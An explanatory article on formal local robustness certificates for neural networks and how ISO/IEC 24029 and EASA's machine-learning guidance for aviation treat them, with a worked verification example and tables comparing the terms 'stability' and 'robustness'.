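# Local robustness certificates in ISO/IEC 24029 and aviation certification guidance

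## What a local robustness certificate proves, and how aviation accepts evidence

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about how a neural network behaves around one input, such as a camera image of a runway or a set of sensor readings. It proves that the network's output stays the same, or within a tolerance, for every altered version of that input in a stated set. Testing shows only what the network does on the versions an engineer tried, not on those in between.

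Engineers want such proofs because a small change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. Ordinary sensor noise may be enough, and an attacker can search for such changes. Two published texts bear on the problem. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is Part 2 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It gives a methodology for using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets a specification. The second text, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU. It is written for EASA's applicants and contains objectives for components that developers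 train instead of program. To understand either text, a reader needs to know exactly what the proof establishes and something about how an aviation authority accepts evidence in general.

### The property

A classifier computes one score for each possible label and answers with the label whose score is highest. Write x for the test input, f(x) for the scores and ε for the radius, the size of the permitted change. In the form that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses, the property is:

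for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

where "argmax" picks out the label with the highest score. A regression network returns a quantity, such as a distance to the runway or the remaining life of a part, and there an exact equality would be too strict. A tolerance δ takes its place:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. All points within distance ε of x form a norm ball, whose shape depends on the norm. Under the L∞ norm, each input value may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the ball is a square in two dimensions and a box in higher dimensions. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the separate changes. L0 counts how many values change, regardless of how much. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering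 Verification Designs* (2024), most work on local robustness concerns L∞ neighbourhoods, which a program can easily represent with one interval per input value.

A certificate covers a set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set, which need not be a norm ball. ISO/IEC give the example of a network that correctly classifies an image as a car and must also classify every rotation of that image within 5 degrees as a car.

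The word "correctly" is needed in that example because the formal property does not require the network's output to be correct. If a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway at x, a certificate at x proves that it makes the same mistake throughout the perturbation set. The guarantee also covers only that set. ISO/IEC name this as the drawback of local properties, because a proof at one test sample does not extend to the other samples in the dataset. A global property would hold over all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify, especially for images, where a single pixel value has no meaning of its own.

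### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is the program that searches for the proof. It usually works on the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the score of a rival label. If the smallest margin in the perturbation set is above zero, no input in that set will be given the rival label. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) formulates the test this way for one rival class at a time. A full certificate needs a positive minimum margin against every rival class.

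Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete in general under the L∞ norm, as *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no greater than the true minimum, because this takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the minimum is too and the proof is complete, but a negative bound leaves the sign of the minimum unknown.

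A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (a concrete x′ in the perturbation set that breaks the property) or no conclusion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these results as 1, −1 and 0, and ISO/IEC list the same three. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but relying on a proof means trusting the verifier that produced it.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Soundness is essential for safety evidence because an unsound verifier may certify a network that fails inside the certified set, whereas an incomplete one only fails to prove some true properties. Completeness usually comes from branch and bound, in which the verifier splits an undecided problem into smaller ones, computes new bounds for each, and keeps splitting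 where the bounds are still too loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how incomplete methods supply the bounds in this procedure.

Complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case and struggle with large networks, while incomplete ones lose precision as networks get deeper, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). A complete verifier that hits its time limit returns no conclusion. Randomized smoothing, another family of methods, scores many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This can be useful evidence, but it is not a proof in the sense meant here.

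### A worked example

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. It has two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its margin for label A over label B is

m = h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.5.

At the test input (1.0, 0.4), the hidden units are 0.6 and 1.4, so m = 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.8 and the network's answer is A. How far can both inputs move, under the L∞ norm, before the answer can change?

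The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network step by step. If each input may move by ε, then x1 − x2 can fall to 0.6 − 2ε and x1 + x2 can fall to 1.4 − 2ε. For ε up to 0.3 both stay positive, and the lower bound on the margin is

(0.6 − 2ε) + 0.5·(1.4 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 0.8 − 3ε.

This is positive for every ε below about 0.267, and for each of those radii interval arithmetic has delivered a certificate.

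The true radius is larger because interval arithmetic bounds the units h1 and h2 separately. Minimizing h1 requires raising x2, while minimizing h2 requires lowering it, so no single input can produce both of the worst cases that interval arithmetic combines. The true minimum is 0.8 − 2ε up to ε = 0.3. Beyond that, it is 0.5 − ε, reached where both inputs equal 1 − ε, and it falls to zero at ε = 0.5.

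| Radius ε | Interval lower bound | Exact minimum of m | Interval method | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | proof | proof |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | inconclusive | proof |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | inconclusive | counterexample |

At ε = 0.4, branch and bound proves the property with one split. If x1 is at least x2, h1 equals x1 − x2; otherwise, h1 is zero. The margin is linear in each case, so a linear program finds its exact minimum. That minimum is 0.1 in both cases, at the point (0.6, 0.6), so the margin is always positive. At ε = 0.6, the verifier can produce the counterexample (0.45, 0.45), where h1 is 0, h2 is 0.9, and the margin is −0.05, so the network outputs B.

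*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the exact robustness radius (0.5 in this example) from the smaller radius that an incomplete verifier certifies (0.267 here), and uses the certified radius to measure how tight a verifier is. Someone who receives only the number 0.267 in a compliance file cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the verifier is weak. The number also means little without its norm. At the same input, the network's true radius in L1 is about 0.533, and under L0 the network is not robust even to a change in one value, since moving x1 alone to 0.4 flips the answer.

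The regression version works the same way. Suppose m is the output, and the developer has to show that it changes by no more than δ = 0.25 when the inputs move by 0.1. The largest true change is 0.2, so the property holds, but interval arithmetic can only bound the change at 0.3 and therefore cannot prove the property.

### How an aviation authority takes evidence

An aviation authority sets objectives, which are statements of what the applicant has to show, and does not normally prescribe how an engineer must design a component. For each objective, the applicant provides a means of compliance (MOC), which is a way of showing that the objective is met. If the authority accepts that a piece of evidence satisfies all or part of an objective, the evidence receives certification credit. A local robustness certificate is one possible piece of evidence for one or more objectives.

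The amount of evidence required for an objective depends on what happens if the function fails. Airborne software and hardware are assigned a development assurance level from A to E based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D), or no effect on safety (E). EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at level A or B, because experience is still limited and means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist. The developer also may not argue for a lower level for a machine-learning item.

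Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took one of the first neural networks through such a process in the United States. The compact network replaced a slow conventional algorithm in a function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the company deliberately chose a level D function, with the pilot always in the loop. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two sides recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved "issue paper", which explained how this evidence would satisfy the airworthiness requirements.

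A simple advisory tool needed a special agreement because of what the usual standard requires. For conventional airborne software, both authorities accept DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee. Under it, engineers trace each requirement to the source code and the code back to the requirements. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that traces to no requirement, or that no requirements-based test reaches, may indicate unintended behaviour.

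Neither check works on trained weights. Cofer (2023) argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a network's layers, neurons and weights, and its individual lines of code, do not represent design choices that can be traced to specific requirements. In the worked example, if training had produced the factor 0.5 in front of h2, no requirement would account for that number, and the three lines of arithmetic that compute m would be the same whether the network was good or bad. Coverage has a similar problem, because a single run at (1.0, 0.4) executes all of that arithmetic with both hidden units active but does not reveal the wrong answer at (0.45, 0.45). Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where one test case can be enough for 100% coverage.

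EASA's response is learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a component developed by training. The evidence comes from the data, the training process and the measured behaviour of the result, rather than from lines of code. Learning assurance also requires an operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and conditions for which the developer designs the component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats the ODD as a key part of the developer's argument, since it also guides the selection of data. A certificate fits this scheme better than the older one because it describes behaviour and needs no explanation of individual weights. But it covers only a small region around one input, not the whole ODD in which the aircraft will use the component.

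### Standards, concept papers and rules

The documents that mention such evidence differ greatly in legal force, and a requirement worded with "shall" may not be legally binding. A table in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) outlines who issues what in Europe: the European Commission issues regulations, EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and special conditions, and the industry body EUROCAE issues technical standards.

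ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a voluntary standard that binds only developers who claim to conform to it or have promised conformity in a contract. In aviation, such a standard carries more weight when an authority recognises it. DO-178C, also written by a committee, became the normal route to approval because the FAA recognised it in an advisory circular and EASA in an acceptable means of compliance. EASA follows the work of the ISO/IEC committee behind 24029-2, but this falls well short of recognising the standard. Industry is also writing its own machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which Bezzecchi and colleagues expected in mid-2026, for levels C and D only.

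A concept paper is a regulator's advance notice of its expectations. EASA states that its paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper calls its means of compliance "anticipated" because EASA expects to accept them but has not adopted them. EASA can still make these expectations concrete for an applicant by referring to the paper in a certification review item, a document used to settle an open question for one project. EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous applications, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

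The next step is a proposed rule, which EASA calls a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) dates NPA 2025-07 to 10 November 2025 and describes it as a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* calls it the first step of a longer rulemaking task, RMT.0742. A proposal shows the direction of the regulator's thinking, but applicants do not have to comply with it.

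Only an adopted rule changes that. A Commission regulation is binding law, and EASA adds detailed provisions under it through its own decisions. An acceptable means of compliance remains optional even after adoption, because an applicant may show that another method meets the same requirement. EASA lists the texts that the rulemaking task may affect, which range from aircrew licensing to aerodromes and include all related certification specifications.

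### Two words with several meanings

Most of the confusion between these documents comes from "stability" and "robustness". What verification researchers call local robustness is closest to what EASA calls stability of the model, and EASA writes that as a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

In EASA's formula, δ limits the input and ε the output, the reverse of the notation used above, so a reader used to research papers may mistake ε for the input bound. EASA also lets both x and x′ range over the input space X. If the formula must hold for every such pair, it applies to the whole space, whereas a certificate fixes x and proves the property only around that point.

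EASA uses "robustness" in a much broader sense that includes fog and snow, rare combinations of conditions, and inputs from outside the developer's training data. Cofer makes a similar distinction between stability, the response to disturbances around training points, and robustness, the response near the boundary of the ODD. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses "sensitivity" for the change in output that an input perturbation causes.

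| Usage | "Stability" | "Robustness" |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The extent to which the output remains the same when inputs vary over a stated domain | Keeping up performance under varying conditions; stability is one of several properties that belong to it |
| EASA | Of a model: small input changes cause only small output changes. Of a learning algorithm: perturbed training data still lead to much the same model | Keeping up performance under all foreseeable conditions, including edge cases, adversarial inputs and inputs unlike the training data |
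| Verification research | Not the usual name for the property | Usually local robustness: the same label for every input in a perturbation set around one input |

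## What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series has three parts, of which only Part 2 is a full international standard. Part 1, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), titled *Overview*, is a technical report that describes existing ways of assessing robustness and contains no requirements. Part 2, published in August 2023, is the only part devoted to proofs. Part 3, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), is a draft dated 8 December 2025 that covers statistical methods. Voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June 2026. Part 2 was published ten months after its vote closed. At the same pace, Part 3 would appear in early 2027.

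A working group on trustworthiness in the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence drafts the series. The editor of all three parts is Arnault Ioualalen, chief executive of Numalis, a company that sells a tool for the kind of neural network robustness analysis the standard describes. He does not decide the content alone, because an editor's job is to bring the national bodies to a consensus, and those bodies vote on the text. For Part 2, the subcommittee worked with its European counterpart, and the British standards body BSI has posted a proposal to adopt the standard in Europe.

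### Model, requirement, check

The introduction to Part 2 describes formal analysis in three steps. An engineer first defines a model that captures every possible behaviour of the system. For a trained network, this model is the function that its weights define. The engineer then writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and a formal method checks whether the model meets it.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) follows this pattern on networks with a single layer of ten ReLU neurons. The target class's score must stay above all the others when each input value varies within an interval around a data point. Marabou, a constraint-based verifier, checked this requirement. It can time out on larger networks, but at this size every query ended in a proof or a counterexample.

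A model of the network in exact arithmetic leaves out the rounding errors of the computer that will run the network, so the developer needs a further argument that the proof applies to the installed system.

### The domain and its attributes

ISO/IEC 24029 defines a domain as a set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that a person or a machine can distinguish, such as the brightness of a pixel or the length of a sentence. In one example, a developer describes the domain of a face-capture system as faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible.

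In an ISO/IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The developer shall determine the domain by clearly defined attributes. The specification should be sufficient for the system to do its task, and the training data should represent the data the network will receive in use. The developer should set bounds on the attributes in the robustness specification.

The standard defines a "bounded domain" more narrowly than the term suggests, as one containing a finite number of objects. The set of all 8-bit colour images with n pixels is bounded because it has at most 256³ⁿ members. For images of only 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 10⁷²². Even if each of the 300 colour values in one such image may move by at most one step up or down, the image has about 10¹⁴³ variants, too many to test. Real-valued sensor readings within a distance ε of a test input form an infinite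 set, so their domain is unbounded in this sense, although verifiers routinely handle such sets. A norm ball over real numbers still meets the standard's requirement, which is that each object in the domain must have a finite number of attributes.

### Stability

Under ISO/IEC 24029, a developer who wants to prove that a network keeps performing when its inputs are noisy must express a stability property. The property can take the form of a closed-end or an open-ended question. A closed-end question, such as whether the variation of the output stays under a given threshold, has a yes-or-no answer. The answer to an open-ended question is the size of the largest stable domain.

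In the worked example, a closed-end question is whether the answer stays A for every input within 0.4 of (1.0, 0.4) under the L∞ norm, and it does. The open-ended question is how large that radius can be while the answer stays A, and the limit is 0.5. A complete verifier that handles only closed-end questions can approximate this limit by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. After a proof at 0.4 and a counterexample at 0.7, it tries 0.55 and finds a counterexample, then tries 0.475 and finds a proof, so the limit lies between 0.475 and 0.55.

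The open-ended question already appears in Part 1, as the "maximum stable space". Its headings list three ways to prove such a property: solvers, optimisation techniques and abstract interpretation (which includes interval arithmetic). However, "largest" has no definite meaning until the developer fixes a shape. In the worked example, the answer is also A throughout the rectangle where x1 runs from 0.6 to 2.0 and x2 from 0 to 1.0, with a smallest margin of 0.1. The rectangle's area is 1.4, while the largest stable square around (1.0, 0.4) has an area of about 1.0, and neither shape contains the other.

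The standard distinguishes a stability property from a stability criterion, which establishes whether the property holds within a specific domain. It requires the criterion to define at least the space of input values, the space of output values and the expected stability property. For a local robustness certificate, these would be the perturbation set, the labels or the output range, and the statement that the label stays the same or the output stays within δ. If a developer uses the criterion to compare networks, the networks must perform the same task, and the criterion must cover the same domain and prove the same objective for each. A developer therefore cannot compare one supplier's certified radius of 0.01 in L∞ with another's certified radius of 0.5 in L2.

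A stability criterion also relies on knowing in advance what the network should output. The developer may already know this or get it from a simulation. The developer can then tell when a certificate proves that a wrong answer is stable, as with the taxiway that the network mistakes for a runway.

### Sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. ISO/IEC consider it especially suitable for regression, and a sensitivity criterion is usually a threshold on the variation over a stated range of inputs. The regression certificate in the worked example fits this description, since it concerns whether the output changes by at most 0.25 when the inputs move by 0.1. It also fits the closed-end form of a stability question, so the two properties overlap for regression networks.

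A note in the published text describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition above it. In ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, sensitivity meant responding to informative changes. The published text also gives "model checking" a definition that the draft gave for "model". Both look like editing errors, which developers will repeat if they copy the definitions into a compliance file.

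Relevance is how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. A developer might check that a vehicle classifier relies most on pixels that show the wheels. Near (1.0, 0.4) in the worked example, a change in x1 moves the margin three times as far as an equal change in x2, so x1 ranks first. This ranking holds throughout the square of radius 0.2, but the two inputs count equally where x2 is larger than x1 and their sum is positive. Whether a label changed is not open to dispute, but experts may disagree about which ranking is right. ISO/IEC accept such disagreement and suggest a vote as one way to settle it.

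A reachability property states which situations a system must never enter, or which it must reach, over a sequence of decisions. In collision avoidance, for example, the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the new positions become the next input. Checking such a property requires a model of the environment as well as of the network. If the environment behaves randomly, the result is a probability. The extra work is useful in aviation because "the aircraft never collide" is itself a safety requirement, whereas "the advisory does not change within this box" is at most a step towards one.

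The following table separates the requirements in clause 5 from the recommendations.

| Subject | The developer shall | The developer should |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Determine it by clearly defined attributes | Make it sufficient for the task, use representative training data, and bound the attributes in the robustness specification |
| Stability | Express a stability property to prove performance under noise; define the input space, output space and expected property | Use it where behaviour is regular, and avoid it for chaotic systems |
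| Sensitivity | Define the domain and the thresholds; analyse a domain when checking that the network stays bounded | (no recommendation worded this way) |
| Relevance | (no requirement for a single network) | Use it for tasks that a human can do; present the domain and the expected results, or a method for evaluating them |
| Reachability | (no requirement on the criterion) | Satisfy the criterion for a given set of initial states |

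### One test sample or a whole domain

Clause 5.1 ties a local property, such as the one about the rotated car, to a single sample from the test dataset. According to ISO/IEC, engineers verify local properties more often than global ones because local ones are easier to specify.

Clause 5.3.2 appears to call for more. Its stability criterion establishes whether a property holds within a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples", and the clause also rules out using only a subset of the domain, such as the training or validation data. It is unclear whether a certificate around one test image meets that description.

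A local robustness certificate can cover a domain if the perturbation set itself counts as one, and the definition allows this. For example, all rotations of one photograph within 5 degrees are a set of possible inputs with one bounded attribute, the angle. Clause 5.2 also describes attributes as what a developer uses to generate a new instance from an existing one. In the worked example, the certificate of radius 0.2 covers every input with x1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6. A developer could state those two ranges as the domain without mentioning the test input, and the proof would be the same. The open-ended question about the largest stable domain also makes sense only if domains can differ in size.

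A stricter reader could take "domain" to mean everything the network is supposed to handle. Clause 5.2 gives this reading some support, since the specification of a domain should be sufficient for the system to do its task, and rotations of a single photograph are not sufficient. ISO/IEC's original proposal for Part 2 also supports it, because it recommended formal methods for properties "proven true on whole domains and not just isolated inputs".

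A stability criterion for a classifier assesses whether one particular decision holds for every input in the domain. If the domain is everything the network has to handle, as the strict reading requires, only a classifier that always gives the same answer could pass, and that classifier would not be useful. Suppose the network in the worked example must handle all inputs from 0 to 2. It answers A at (1.0, 0.4) and B at (0.45, 0.45), so no stability criterion can hold over the whole range. The domain therefore has to be a region in which one answer is right throughout. Clause 5.3.2 supports this, since it describes the criterion as well suited to domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar".

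Such a region can be far larger than a small ball around a test input. If the inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and closing speed of another aircraft, an engineer can define the region with a few ranges. Clause 5.1 names air traffic collision avoidance as an application where engineers can specify global properties this way. Nobody can specify the set of all images that show a runway in terms of pixel values, so for cameras engineers use perturbation sets around test images instead.

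The two clauses are therefore compatible, but the domain determines what a developer may claim. Each certificate satisfies clause 5.3.2 only for its own perturbation set, so even a thousand certificates would not prove stability for inputs between those sets. A compliance file that reports "stability over the domain" without defining the domain would omit something the clause requires, and a reader could easily take the claim to cover the whole range of operation.

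### Clauses 6 and 7

ISO and IEC sell the 23-page standard. The free preview ends in clause 5.4 and a longer public extract ends in clause 6.1, so for the remaining clauses, readers without a copy have to rely on the contents list and documents that cite those clauses.

The public part of clause 6 matches verification methods to types of network. For piecewise linear networks, such as those built with ReLU, the clause lists solvers, mixed-integer linear programming and several methods from the research literature. For binarized networks, whose parameters are mostly binary, an engineer can translate the network exactly into a Boolean formula. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep an internal state, one option is to train a simpler "shadow model" that approximates the network and verify that model instead. A proof about the shadow model does not carry over to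 the original network unless the developer also bounds the difference between them. For transformers, the hardest part to verify is the self-attention layers, which relate every part of the input to every other part.

ISO/IEC's contents list shows that clause 6 next covers types of input data, then the methods: solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. Clause 7 follows the life cycle of a network. It has headings on identifying the recognised features and checking separability for the design stage, and on covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations for verification and validation, followed by deployment and operation. The draft of Part 3 refers to clause 7.4 for the effects of changed arithmetic and reordered expressions when a developer moves a network to new hardware.

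The phrase "covering parts of the input domain" is consistent with reading clause 5.3.2 to mean that a developer proves stability region by region. The heading alone does not specify how many parts are enough.

### No prescribed norm, radius or pass rate

Clause 5 does not prescribe a norm, a radius or a share of test inputs that a verifier must certify. Its figures, including the 5 degrees, are illustrations. The kind of perturbation also varies between examples. The introduction to Part 2 gives the example of checking whether a network changes its label when one arbitrary pixel changes, which limits the number of changed pixels, as the L0 norm does. The rotations in clause 5.1 do not form a norm ball. The L∞ ball, the usual choice in research, does not appear in either place.

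ISO/IEC 24029 describes the requirement that a verifier checks as a "proxy" for changes in the environment. A verifier cannot take fog or a dirty lens as input, so an engineer has to write a formula for how the pixel values change, and the verifier proves something about that formula. The proof does not show how well the formula represents real fog or dirt.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers open. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has to be specific to its context and follows Freiesleben and Grote in treating it as a relation between four things. In a stability or sensitivity criterion, these are roughly the output that has to hold (the target), the change in the input (the modifier), the range over which the claim applies (the domain) and the permitted variation (the tolerance threshold). The right values differ between applications, so a single radius for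 medical scans, speech and runway images would make no sense. The operator of a shoplifting detector, for instance, may accept false alerts in order to miss fewer thefts.

Clause 5 leaves the developer to derive the radius from the sensor and the environment, so two suppliers of similar runway detectors could both follow it with radii that differ by a factor of a hundred. It also gives no rule for deciding whether a result is good enough. If a verifier proves the property for 60% of the test images and runs out of time on the rest, whoever assesses the evidence has to decide whether that is sufficient.

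### Statistical methods in Part 3

The draft of Part 3 assesses the same properties by sampling. In the method closest to a certificate, an engineer estimates the probability that an input in a chosen region violates the robustness property and compares it with a critical probability set beforehand. ISO/IEC state that such methods "are not sound but can explore the entire input space" and can provide counterexamples. Here "explore" means drawing samples from anywhere in the space without checking every point.

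Without soundness, a method can pass a network even when the property is false, as the worked example shows. At a radius of 0.51, just beyond the true limit, the network outputs B in one corner of the square around (1.0, 0.4), covering about one part in 5,200 of the area. If the critical probability is one in 1,000 and the samples are uniform, an accurate estimate passes the network, whereas a complete verifier would produce a counterexample. Whether this matters depends on how inputs arise in service. For random sensor noise, one in 5,200 may be tolerable, but an attacker would try to produce inputs in that corner.

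Sampling needs only repeated runs of the network, so it works on networks too large for a complete verifier. It can take many runs, however, when failures must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in 100,000, an engineer who samples at random needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. The draft therefore refers to techniques from reliability engineering that steer the simulation towards rare events. It also covers ways to estimate the smallest change that flips a decision. Developers should use these estimates only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure, because an estimate, unlike a certified radius, may be too large.

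The draft of Part 3 has a stricter procedure for setting thresholds than clause 5 of Part 2, but is no more specific about their values. It requires the developer to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice. This prevents the developer from choosing a threshold to fit the result, but still allows a lenient one.

Engineers can also use the two methods together. Part 1 describes combining statistical, formal and empirical methods as normal practice, with each covering a different aspect of robustness. For a runway detector, an engineer could sample widely across weather and approach angles to find weak regions, then try to certify the network around inputs in those regions.

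### What conformity would mean

A developer can claim conformity only to Part 2, because Part 1 contains no requirements and Part 3 is still a draft. The developer would have to meet every applicable "shall", which in clause 5 mainly means defining the domain and stating each criterion completely. ISO does not certify products or companies, so the claim would rest on the developer's own declaration or on an outside assessor.

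A claim that a network was "assessed in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-2" would concern the assessment, not the quality of the network. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, and clause 5 does not require a favourable result. A developer could define a domain, state a stability criterion, run a sound verifier, receive a counterexample and still have followed the clause. An authority that reads such a claim still has to ask what the developer tried to prove, over which inputs, and with what result.

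A favourable result would also not fully settle whether a system is robust. ISO/IEC note in Part 1 that stability and robustness may each occur without the other. For example, a detector that labels every image "runway" is perfectly stable but useless to a pilot. ISO/IEC nevertheless call stability a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the output more predictable.

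## What EASA's guidance asks for on stability and robustness

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to state and check a property of a network, while EASA's guidance sets out what an applicant has to demonstrate and at which stage of development. EASA labels each objective with letters and a number, where LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation. The objectives relevant to local certificates are in the learning assurance part of the 2024 concept paper (Issue 02). EASA words all of them with "should" and gives most of them an anticipated means of compliance, sometimes only a sentence long.

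### The W-shaped process

In conventional development assurance, engineers follow a V, working down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA turns the V into a W because a machine-learning component goes through verification twice. The applicant first captures the requirements for the AI/ML constituent (the part of the system that contains the model), defines the ODD, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it on test data. Engineers then convert the trained model into the inference model, which runs on the target platform, verify the inference model and integrate it with the sensors and other equipment. The process ends with a check that the verification was complete and a check against the original requirements.

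Developers go through parts of the W many times. If the trained model does badly in verification, they return to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data set and require a new, independent one. Certificates centred on the old test inputs would then need replacing too. EASA does not yet accept online learning, in which a network keeps updating its weights in service and a certificate would no longer apply after the first update.

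| Objective | What the applicant should show | Inputs or changes concerned | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithms | Changes in the training data, the random starting weights, the optimisation method or its settings | Managing the effects of these changes |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Sensor noise and similar fluctuations, throughout the ODD | Verification cases |
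| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Rare conditions in the ODD, out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial inputs | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" means |
| LM-14 | That the generalisation bounds hold | The test data set | Recorded evidence |
| LM-16 | That verification of the trained model is complete | For stability, the whole ODD | Checks of procedures, results and coverage |
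| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 | Verification cases |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Rare conditions in the ODD, out-of-distribution inputs | Test cases |

### The applicant sets the levels

Under LM-02, the applicant captures the requirements for the learning process before training starts. These requirements include metrics for the model's stability and robustness, each with an acceptable level that the applicant defines and documents. The acceptable levels generally depend on the use case. For stability, EASA adds that the level of the perturbation "should be representative of the ODD".

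That is as close as the learning and implementation objectives come to specifying a radius. Neither the objectives nor their anticipated means of compliance give a value for the radius, a norm, or a share of inputs that must pass. The formula in the glossary requires only that its two bounds be greater than zero. Any ReLU network can meet it for any output bound if the applicant can choose a small enough input bound, because the network's output can change only at a limited rate. The levels set under LM-02 therefore determine how demanding the stability objective is.

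The machine-learning team cannot set those levels alone. EASA lists LM-02 among the sources of derived requirements, which either do not trace to a higher-level requirement or specify behaviour beyond it. The applicant should validate each derived requirement and pass it to the safety assessment. For example, if a team sets the noise level for a runway camera at two grey levels out of 255 and that figure is not in any system requirement, the team has to justify it. The safety engineers then have to consider what happens if real noise reaches five grey levels.

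### Stability of the learning algorithm

Under LM-11, the applicant analyses whether training still produces much the same model when the training data or procedure changes. For the data, EASA lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. For the procedure, it lists random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training). Managing the effects of these changes also helps to show that the learning process is repeatable.

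A certificate cannot show this because it is a proof about one fixed set of weights. Suppose retraining changed the factor in front of h2 in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.4. The network would still output A at (1.0, 0.4), but the true radius would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. The original network has a valid certificate at radius 0.4, but the retrained one outputs B at (0.6, 0.6), which is within that radius.

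Certificates could still help measure the effect of retraining. A developer could train the network ten times from different random starts and compare the certified radii at the same inputs. EASA does not mention this use. The comparison would be part of an analysis under LM-11 but would not prove that the algorithm is stable.

### Stability of the trained model

LM-12 is the objective closest to a local certificate. Under this objective, the applicant verifies the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD, against the perturbations expected in operation from input fluctuations such as sensor noise. A perturbation set such as an L∞ ball can describe this kind of change.

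The verification should include nominal cases, edge cases, corner cases and singular points. EASA's glossary defines an edge case as a situation in which one ODD parameter takes a rare value, such as a very low sun. In a corner case, at least two parameters take rare values together, such as a low sun and a flooded runway. A verifier can check robustness around a rare input as well as around a common one, but the developer first has to obtain an example of the rare input.

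A singular point is a place where a mathematical object is undefined or stops being well-behaved, for instance because it has no derivative there. EASA does not specify which object it means. If it means the network, a ReLU network has singular points wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. In the worked example, h1 switches along the line x1 = x2, and the worst input at radius 0.4, (0.6, 0.6), lies on that line. A large network has far too many such points to test one by one, but a certificate covers all those inside its perturbation set. If EASA means the physical relation that the network approximates, engineers have to find the singular points from their knowledge of the problem, and a verifier that analyzes only the network will not help.

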